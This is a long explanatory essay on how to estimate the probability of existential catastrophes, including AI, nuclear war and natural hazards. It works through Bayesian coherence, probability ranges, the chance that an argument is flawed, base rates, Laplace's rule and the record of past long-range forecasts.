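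Extinction through AI fails most of these tests, or they cannot be applied to it. Nobody can check whether events of this kind happen as often as forecasters say. Skilled forecasters disagree. Even for a much smaller AI disaster, Samotsvety's six answers ranged from 1% to 40%. No trader can profit from a correct forecast of extinction. The estimates do respond to news, though people disagree about how much they should. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

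Hickman chose an example closer to the difficult cases, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before February 2022 there was no agreed way to calculate the chance that it would happen. Metaculus users put it at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that people can usefully forecast an event that has no obvious reference class. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering at the border, and forecasters learned the answer within eleven weeks.

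Alexander also denies that a probability must show how much its author knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

The chance of heads on the first throw is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin, but 11 in 12, or about 92%, for the other. Similarly, two forecasters who both give a 5% chance of catastrophe in the next decade may revise their estimates by very different amounts after the same accident. A government deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know how much new evidence would change the estimate it is using.

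### What coherence can do

On the Bayesian reading, a probability is a degree of belief, but not every set of beliefs is acceptable, which is usually shown with bets. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon within ten years and a 5% chance that any country will. They should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if Russia does, and to sell for $5 a ticket that costs them $100 if any country does. After both trades they are $5 down. They stay $5 down if nobody uses a weapon, and also if Russia does, since the two payouts then cancel out. If only another country does, they lose $105. They lose money whatever happens, because their beliefs contradict each other. Beliefs that obey the rules of probability never allow a guaranteed loss.

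Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. One reader of AI as Normal Technology observed that share prices can reflect the end of a company but not the end of the world. A worried person and a sceptic can still bet if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic could pay $100 now and get $105 back in ten years if humanity survives. A worried person who gives extinction a 10% chance in that time expects to repay $94.50 on average, while a sceptic who gives it 0.01% expects to get back almost the full $105. Leaving interest aside, both should accept. The bet shows what each of them believes, but the sceptic's eventual profit would be weak evidence of who was right, because both thought survival was more likely.

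Bayesians also require people to revise their beliefs in a particular way. For a catastrophe $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(X\mid E)}{P(\text{not }X\mid E)}=\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}\times\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid \text{not }X)}.$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely the evidence is if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't.

This rule can expose mistakes that are hard to see otherwise. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000. These three numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 contributes 1 in 100,000 to the current risk, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure, so anyone who would be that alarmed by the attack should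 put the risk higher now.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, though, and people who update by the same rule may not come to agree soon. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at one in a million, and both accept that some new evidence is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The first moves to 53% and the second to 1 in 100,000. The second person would need six independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 50%. That much evidence may not appear within a decade unless the catastrophe happens.

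Some critics doubt that the Bayesian theorems apply to such questions. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that none of the theorems usually offered in support of Bayesianism covers reasoning as complex as Einstein's, and that they generally allow non-Bayesian reasoning to be correct. But one can check probabilities for coherence to catch contradictions without believing that all good reasoning is Bayesian.

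Alexander adds that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Taken literally, this rule would give 50% each to AI, nuclear war and a pandemic as the first cause of human extinction this decade, a total of 150%. He would answer that we know only one cause can come first, that the world has lasted a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it. Since everyone knows at least that much, the 50% rule doesn't help here in practice, and we still have to decide how much each piece of knowledge should count.

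### Ranges instead of single numbers

When the evidence doesn't justify a single figure, a forecaster can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that instead of giving an AI model a 40% chance of producing false information, an evaluator could say the chance lies between 25% and 50%. Statisticians call this an imprecise probability. The lower figure is the most the forecaster would pay for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens, and the upper figure is the least they would sell one for. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. This method distinguishes between Alexander's coins, since the fair coin gets exactly 50% and the coin with the unknown bias might get 10% to 90%.

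A hypothetical forecaster thinks that AI able to take control from humanity has a 10% to 60% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If it arrives, they give a 0.1% to 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows within the same ten years. Multiplying the two lower figures, and then the two upper ones, gives a range of 0.01% to 12% for the chance of such a catastrophe.

A range this wide still settles some questions. The forecaster should support a precaution that would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.001%, and oppose one that only a risk above 20% could justify. But the range gives no answer for a measure that is worthwhile only above 1%. The usual objection to imprecise probabilities is that they tend to give no answer on exactly the questions people argue about. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what maximum probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept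 in return for faster economic growth, without predicting the risk itself. Such a threshold helps only if it falls outside the forecaster's range.

Evidence doesn't always narrow a range. If the forecaster learns something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range of 0.01% to 12% becomes 0.1% to 58%. The ratio between the upper and lower odds stays the same, but the gap in percentage points grows almost fivefold.

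A forecaster who gives a range must still justify its limits. A critic who asks why the forecaster said 12% can equally ask why a limit is 0.1% and not 0.001%. Estimates can also fall within a narrow range even when nobody knows much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 100%. The models probably learned from much the same texts, including the same published estimates, so they may agree mainly because they are repeating those estimates.

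Other approaches do without probabilities. When people can't agree on the probabilities or even on a model, analysts call the situation deep uncertainty. They then test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* thinks defenders of explicit probabilities should compare their method with this one rather than with looser habits of thought. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing courses of action, criticising them as hard as the decision warrants, and choosing the one that best survives the criticism.

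Both methods avoid false precision, but somebody has to decide which futures and which criticisms to take seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that governments don't test their budgets against alien invasions, but this is sensible only because an invasion is so improbable. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology made the more general point that preparing for one danger often means preparing less well for another, and that any choice between them reflects a view of how likely they are.

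### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even where a good theory exists, anyone who uses its result must allow for a flawed argument, as with the survey answer of 1 in 15 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who wrote *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then

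$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

If anything, 1 in 1,000 underestimates the chance of a serious flaw. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and his colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake, but their model left out a reaction of one of the materials, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

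The safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven is a closer case. It put the chance that the machine would convert the earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to exclude. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis treated the earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

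A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail together only once in a million cases. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error adds just one in a billion to the estimate. Independence matters because two reports that rest on the same mistaken theory are no better than one.

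The same formula lowers very high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. For illustration, the table treats that figure as the conclusion of an argument that might be unsound.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Total |
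|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

In the fourth row, a 10% chance that the argument is wrong raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to almost 11%. To end up at 99% risk, a person has to be almost certain of the whole argument, or think that catastrophe is nearly inevitable even if the argument is wrong. Few long arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet deserve such confidence. The possibility of error also matters for Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. If there is a 1% chance that his reasons are wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they are, the total risk is at least 1 in 1,000.

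The formula's weak point is the risk assigned to the case where the argument is flawed. In the first two rows, lowering that risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million cuts the total by a factor of 500. That input can't be calculated and has to come from judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too. The formula also corrects only the output of a particular argument. Forecasters who have already allowed for being wrong, as the XPT's participants were free to do, would count the same doubt twice if they used it.

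### What a government may act on

Doubts about the estimates don't show whether the true risk is high or low. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of moving from "nobody can predict what AI will do" to "so it will be fine". Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. Nobody would have a reference class for that or know what the aliens want, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship is harmless.

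Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the crude form of this mistake. They say governments should act on the risk, and they recommend policies that help even if it turns out to be negligible. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked how they could be so confident if forecasts in this area are unreliable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay from 2025, they argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few organisations whose failure would affect everyone. These are serious reasons, but "likely to increase" is still a judgement about an unprecedented situation, with no past frequencies or precise theory to support it.

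Their main defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. These people must justify their estimates, including against the suspicion that the estimates are too high, so the critics leave aside reasons why they might be too low. A person can accept this rule and still believe that the risk is 5%, because the rule concerns what a state may do and gives no evidence about the risk. One can also apply the rule to the makers of a dangerous technology, since people who never agreed to live with it might reasonably reject the risk that its makers impose on them.

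The two sides are closer on this than they sound. An article in Lawfare argues that regulators need not wait for an exact measurement of AI's dangers, though it allows that the benefits lost through regulation might outweigh the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but asks for a stronger justification when the harm has not yet appeared. How strong that justification must be is a question of political values that better forecasts would not answer.

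The critics do disagree with their opponents about facts. The 2025 essay calls the loss of control over AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find this out. Likewise, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The critics say a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement made today could settle it. This distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't make a speculative risk small. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the probability for anyone deciding today is 2%.

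Another difficulty is that AI has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, one can first ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. One reader of the 2024 essay doubted that the corresponding question about AI makes sense, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting what will actually happen, including any precautions people take. The resulting probability is well defined, but a government can't learn from it how much a particular precaution would reduce the risk.

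Nothing in the dispute rules out giving a probability to an event without precedent, though no theorem makes that probability reliable. It is an empirical question whether the people who give these numbers know anything that others don't, and both camps accept part of the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor would count success at predicting AI milestones as evidence that a forecaster will predict later milestones well. Hickman would go further and trust people less about the danger itself if the pace of AI keeps surprising them. Her inference depends on whether skill at questions that resolve in a year or two carries over to a catastrophe that has never happened. Only the record of past forecasts can begin to show how far such skill carries over.

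## What can reference classes and base rates contribute?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so forecasters estimate base rates from related things they can count, such as the years humanity has survived, the solar storms of the last two centuries or the species that people have wiped out. Some of these base rates are good evidence about the next ten or twenty years, while others depend mostly on what the forecaster chose to count. The best ones concern natural hazards, because asteroids and volcanoes threatened our ancestors much as they threaten us.

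### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The limit on natural extinction risk mentioned earlier comes from how long humanity has already lasted. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how probable that survival would be at different hazard rates. At a constant yearly rate $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The method covers all natural causes, including any nobody has thought of.

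A longer record gives a tighter limit. The table converts the results to ten- and twenty-year periods, using the 10% standard for "probably" and the one-in-a-million standard for "almost certainly".

| Start of the record | Length in years | Ten-year risk probably below | Twenty-year risk probably below | Ten-year risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,400 |
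| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far smaller. The XPT superforecasters' median estimate for natural causes, about 1 in 2 million a year, is below all of them.

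The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A new natural disease can now spread by air travel, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The record still helps a little in such cases, because anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or at least 870 times under the strictest limit.

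Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that the record covers only extinction, when a collapse of civilisation without recovery is also an existential catastrophe. Small bands of hunters could survive a disaster that would bring down a society dependent on power grids and world trade. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the same calculation for that period gives a ten-year risk of collapse probably below 1 in 430. This figure assumes that modern civilisation is as robust as the first farming societies.

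### Only survivors can count

Using survival as evidence has a more basic problem. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to record it, so everyone who examines their own species' history finds that it survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

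Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection with models in which humans must reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before they can study their past. If the extinction rate were very high, most human species would die out first, and the few that reached that stage would have done so unusually fast. With an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year and a stage that takes a million years on average, the survivors would typically have existed for only about 1,000 years when they reached it, whereas we have existed for 200,000. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias therefore changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

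The correction fails if science always takes nearly the same long time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every observer would then see a long record of survival, however dangerous the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this assumption implausible because it almost completely rules out science developing early. They point out that some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other species provide a further check, since their extinction would not have stopped us from studying them. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals corresponds to 1 in 56,000 per decade, which is below every ten-year limit in the table except the strictest, 1 in 87,000.

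Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He considers events that each have a 10% chance of ending all life. If $r$ is the number of such events one would expect in the period, the chance that $k$ happen and life survives them all is

$$e^{-r}\,\frac{r^k}{k!}\times 0.9^k.$$

The factor $0.9^k$ is the same for every $r$, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rates. If geologists find nine such events, nine is still the best estimate of $r$. Someone who compares only worlds with survivors would estimate ten, but survival is also more likely where $r$ is low, and accounting for that brings the estimate back down to nine.

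The disagreement is sharpest for events that would certainly kill everyone, because the record contains none and the only evidence is that we exist. Thomas counts our existence as evidence of a low rate. Tegmark and Bostrom, whom he quotes, argue that observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived, however often planets were sterilised. Both sides can accept the limits on the rate of natural extinction, provided that science did not need an almost fixed time to develop.

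### Laplace's rule and the starting date

For hazards that are only decades old, forecasters often use the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that an event has the same unknown probability $p$ every year and that, before seeing any evidence, we consider all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of $n$ quiet years is $(1-p)^n$, which averages $1/(n+1)$ over all values of $p$. For $n+m$ quiet years the average is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next $m$ years are quiet if the last $n$ were, so the chance of at least one event is

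$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a probability of 10/92, or about 11%, that someone will use one in war in the next ten years, and 20/102, or about 20%, in the next twenty.

Other readings of the same history give different answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most XPT forecasters who discussed a base rate for nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and found one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as separate events. Some left out the Second World War as exceptional. The table applies several methods to the use of nuclear weapons in war.

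| Method | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 quiet years | 11% | 20% |
| Laplace's rule, with 1945 added as a year of use | 20% | 35% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 6% | 10% |
| Yearly rate of $1/(3n)$, a formula Baum uses | 4% | 8% |
| Rule of three: yearly rate of $3/n$, a 95% upper limit | 31% | 53% |

The XPT's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, less than half the figure of about 9% that Laplace's rule would have given for those eight years. Their median estimates for a global catastrophe and for extinction through nuclear weapons were about an eighth and a four-thousandth of this 4%. There is no history of nuclear wars from which to estimate these fractions, so the base rate helps only with the chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people.

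Laplace's rule can give absurd results when the record is short. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without destroying humanity, so the rule gives a 10/15, or 67%, chance that the technology will do so in the next ten years and an 80% chance in the next twenty. Counting from the first AI research in the mid-1950s lowers the ten-year figure to 12%. The rule would also have given every past invention, four years after its arrival, a 67% chance of destroying humanity within the following decade.

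The fault lies in the starting belief, which treats all values of $p$ as equally plausible and so implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. Four quiet years are too few to correct for that. A more general version of the rule is $m/(n+m+b)$, where a larger $b$ represents a lower initial estimate and $b=1$ gives Laplace's formula. Setting $b=1{,}000$ corresponds to an initial yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. The ten-year estimate is then 0.99% after four quiet years and 0.92% after 81, so here it depends almost entirely on the starting belief.

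In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) warns against starting the count at a recent landmark, and compares time with latitude. Someone born in Scotland who knew only the lands to the south could use the number of people born there as a rough guide to how many were born further north. Counting only those born between the Mediterranean and Scotland would give much too low a figure, because the landmark is so close. The invention of nuclear weapons is a similarly recent landmark. But nuclear war was impossible before then, so starting with the first humans would be worse, and a more realistic starting belief is a better remedy than a longer record.

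Simpson defends a version of the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. It would be surprising to be among the first 1%, so we can roughly estimate how many people are still to be born from the number born so far. He estimates a risk of 0.2% a year over the coming century, or about 2% over ten years and 4% over twenty. Ord's 1 in 6 implies a similar risk, but the agreement means little because Simpson uses no information about weapons, diseases or AI.

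### Counting near misses

A forecaster with no nuclear wars to count since 1945 can count close calls instead. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, lists eight between 1950 and 1995, seven of them during the Cold War, and calculates the yearly hazard as

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{\alpha T}\times p_{\text{esc}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of known incidents in $T$ years, $\alpha$ is the share of all incidents that became known, and $p_{\text{esc}}$ is the chance that an incident escalates to a nuclear exchange. For the Cold War, $N$ is 7 and $T$ is 41.

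| Scenario | Share of incidents known | Chance of escalation | Yearly hazard | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.55% | 14% |

Every row uses the same number of known incidents, so the roughly fourteenfold difference in the hazard comes entirely from the two assumed inputs. Alfano acknowledges this and calls the work a scenario analysis. He assumes a hazard typically three to ten times lower for the years since 1991.

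The chance of escalation is especially hard to estimate. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, roughly a hundred times Alfano's optimistic value. False alarms were probably less dangerous than that crisis, but nobody can rerun them to find out. Near misses help a forecaster understand how a war might start, but using them to calculate its probability still requires guessing how likely they were to escalate.

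### From a solar storm to a million deaths

The choice of method affects the estimate even for a natural hazard with a written record. Samotsvety collected several estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859.

| Method | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to recent magnetic data and extend it to the strength of the 1859 storm | 0.7% |
| Assume a 50% chance of another such storm within 165 years, the time since the last one | 4.1% |
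| Use reconstructions of earlier storms | 6.4% |
| Laplace's rule, with the 1859 storm as one event in 165 years | 11.3% |

The highest figure is probably too high, because the record starts with the storm and also counts it. If the record starts just after the storm, Laplace's rule gives 10/176, or 5.7%. The lowest figure comes from David Roodman, whose 95% range extended to 11.9%, so it doesn't contradict the others. If 0.7% is right, there was an 11% chance of seeing such a storm in the last 165 years, which is only mildly surprising. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the average interval between catastrophic geomagnetic storms at no more than a few hundred years, which fits the higher figures better. The geophysicist Love, whom Beard and colleagues quote, described the probability as "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

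Samotsvety's forecasters preferred the methods that gave a 4.1% to 11.3% chance of such a storm per decade. They put the chance that the storm would kill a million people in a year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.0004% to 1.1% per decade. Samotsvety's published range is slightly narrower, at 0.00066% to 0.71%, with 0.2% as the best estimate. More storm records could improve the estimate of how often such storms occur, but would do little to improve the estimate of deaths. No storm of that strength has occurred since the world came to depend on satellites and continent-wide power grids, so estimating how many people would die requires engineering analysis.

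### Extending the tail

When a forecaster extends a curve from small disasters to much larger ones, the result depends heavily on the curve's slope. The power law behind titotal's cautionary figure for terrorism, a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within fifty years, shows how heavily. If $S(x)$ is the chance that an attack kills at least $x$ people, and $x_0$ is the size at which the data end, the curve beyond that point is

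$$S(x)=S(x_0)\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^k.$$

The extrapolation covers seven orders of magnitude, so raising $k$ by 1 divides the result by 10 million. The fitted exponent varied by 1.5 over the years, which is enough to change the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

The choice of curve matters even more. Beard and colleagues mention power laws for deaths from biological weapons and an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza. Suppose 1 in 100 epidemics of some kind kill at least a million people. Under a power law with $k=1$, 1 in 100,000 would kill at least a billion. Under an exponential distribution that gives the same chance of a million deaths, the chance of a billion is 1 in $10^{2000}$. Data on small epidemics may not be enough to distinguish the two curves, and neither curve allows for a pathogen that somebody designed to spread and kill.

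An attack that killed everyone would also need different means from most terrorist attacks, which use bombs and guns. We can't learn how hard it is to engineer a disease by counting past bombings. A curve fitted to deaths caused by AI would fail for the same reason. titotal notes that there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any result would probably be tiny but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

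### Rival reference classes for AI

People who compare AI with earlier cases disagree about which cases are similar. The table uses simple counts for five reference classes. The numbers of technologies and predictions are illustrative, since no agreed list of either exists. If none of $N$ past cases ended in catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a probability of $1/(N+2)$ that the next one will.

| Reference class | Result of a simple count | Main difference from AI |
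|---|---|---|
| New technologies, none of which has caused extinction | 20% with 3 on the list, 4.5% with 20, 0.1% with 1,000 | Earlier technologies could not make plans |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | About 1.8% lost in 120 years, or 0.15% per decade | Animals did not design or supervise humans |
| Other hominin species | All extinct, but over many thousands of years | They competed with our ancestors for food and land |
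| Predictions of doom, none of which has come true | 0.5% for the next one, if 200 have failed | Most rested on quite different evidence |
| Forecasts of human-level AI | 12% for its arrival in ten years, after 70 years without it | Arrival is not the same as catastrophe |

A long list of new technologies makes the record look more reassuring, but most of the items, such as the bicycle, could never have killed everyone. A list limited to technologies that might do so would contain nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and little else, which is too few to support any conclusion. The 20% comes almost entirely from the starting belief in Laplace's rule. All these figures also cover a technology's whole lifetime, so the chance for a single decade would be lower.

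People who fear AI often prefer to compare humanity with species that encountered a more capable one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluates 29,400 vertebrate species and reports that about 543 have been lost since 1900. At the natural rate, about seven would have disappeared. Humans have therefore been very dangerous to other species, usually without intending to exterminate them, yet more than 98% of vertebrate species are still here. The comparison is relevant only if AI becomes more capable than people and acts independently of them. To get an overall probability, a forecaster would have to multiply its result by the chance that such AI arrives within the forecast period.

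Sceptics more often point to past failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation that their fears must share a common pattern, but that each prediction still needs judging on its own reasoning. The blog Cold Button Issues, in *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, discusses Ryan Briggs's broader version of the sceptics' argument, which includes prophecies that gods would end the world. One reply is that modern arguments are more sophisticated than ancient ones. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the sceptics' argument valid but weak, because it only extends a historical trend.

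The failed predictions are good evidence that people predict doom whether or not it is near. If so, a new prediction should by itself barely change our estimate, which could still be high if other evidence supports it. Even taken at face value, 200 failures leave a 0.5% chance that the next prediction is right, which is 5,000 times the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2030. Only survivors could compile such a record, but on Thomas's argument it still counts as evidence.

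Past forecasts about AI itself are mainly relevant to timing. The 12% in the table reflects neither the failed predictions that the XPT's sceptics recalled nor the unexpectedly fast progress that its worried forecasters stressed. Laplace's rule would give the same figure whether AI research had made no progress for twenty years or systems were passing a new test every month.

### From several base rates to one estimate

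A forecaster can limit the damage from a badly chosen reference class by using several classes and choosing them before calculating the probability each implies. The forecaster then picks a starting point within the resulting range and adjusts it for specific differences between the case and the classes, giving the size of each adjustment and the reason for it.

Samotsvety's estimate for natural pandemics partly follows this pattern. Four pandemics in a hundred years each killed a million people in a year, which gives a 33.5% chance of another within ten years. The forecasters listed reasons to go lower (better treatments and the lessons of Covid-19) and reasons to go higher (growing resistance to antibiotics and public reluctance to accept new restrictions). Their answers averaged 22%. They didn't say how much weight they gave each reason, so a reader who disagrees about antibiotics can't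 work out how to change the result.

A fuller version might estimate the probability that a nuclear catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within ten years. The methods above, excluding the rule of three because it gives an upper limit, put the probability of nuclear war or any wartime use of nuclear weapons at about 1% to 20%. A forecaster starts at 6% and raises this by half, to 9%, because of the growing tension between nuclear powers and the non-renewal of arms treaties that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes. They then judge that between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 such cases would grow into a global catastrophe, which gives 0.45% to 1.8%. The XPT medians for 2030, converted to ten years, are about 0.6% for superforecasters and 1.2% for nuclear experts, both within this range. A critic can dispute the 6%, the increase or the final fraction separately. Some XPT forecasters would reject the increase,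 because they thought colleagues who saw the present as unusually dangerous were giving too much weight to recent events.

Comparing methods can also expose a mistake. Samotsvety first guessed that three to ten volcanic eruptions in the last 2,000 years would each kill a million people if they happened today, which gives a 1.5% to 5% chance of such an eruption per decade. A second calculation, based on how often large eruptions occur and how likely they are to affect cities or cause wider disruption, gave only 0.09% to 0.48%. The forecasters rechecked their list, decided that probably zero to four of the eruptions would be that deadly today, and settled on 0.2% to 2%.

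The best adjustments to a base rate come from direct knowledge of the case. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the earth about once in 500,000 years, so the base rate for a century is 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have now tracked 95% of these asteroids, and Ord's estimate for the coming century, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, is 1 in 120,000. The base rate was a sensible estimate before these observations, which lowered it by a factor of 24.

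Nobody can yet adjust a base rate for AI in this way. A forecaster who sees advanced AI as another machine will choose the class of new technologies, while one who sees it as a rival to humanity will choose displaced species. Either choice depends on a view about whether people will keep control, which is the main thing the forecaster wanted to find out.

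## How have past forecasts over such horizons turned out?

Few people wrote down numerical forecasts ten or twenty years ago on questions that have since been resolved. The best test so far comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. His main study, published in 2005, covered events up to five years ahead and found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. He had also asked small groups about the next 10 and 25 years, but could not score all of those answers until 2022.

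### Nuclear powers and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the outcomes of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes, such as a secession in Sudan or a transfer of territory between Ukraine and Russia.

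All the forecasters were highly educated, but only some were specialists who had worked on the topic they were forecasting. For nuclear weapons, 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists. For borders, 9 of the 34 were. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases. The table combines all three horizons. Lower Brier scores are better.

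| Measure | Nuclear, specialists | Nuclear, others | Borders, specialists | Borders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
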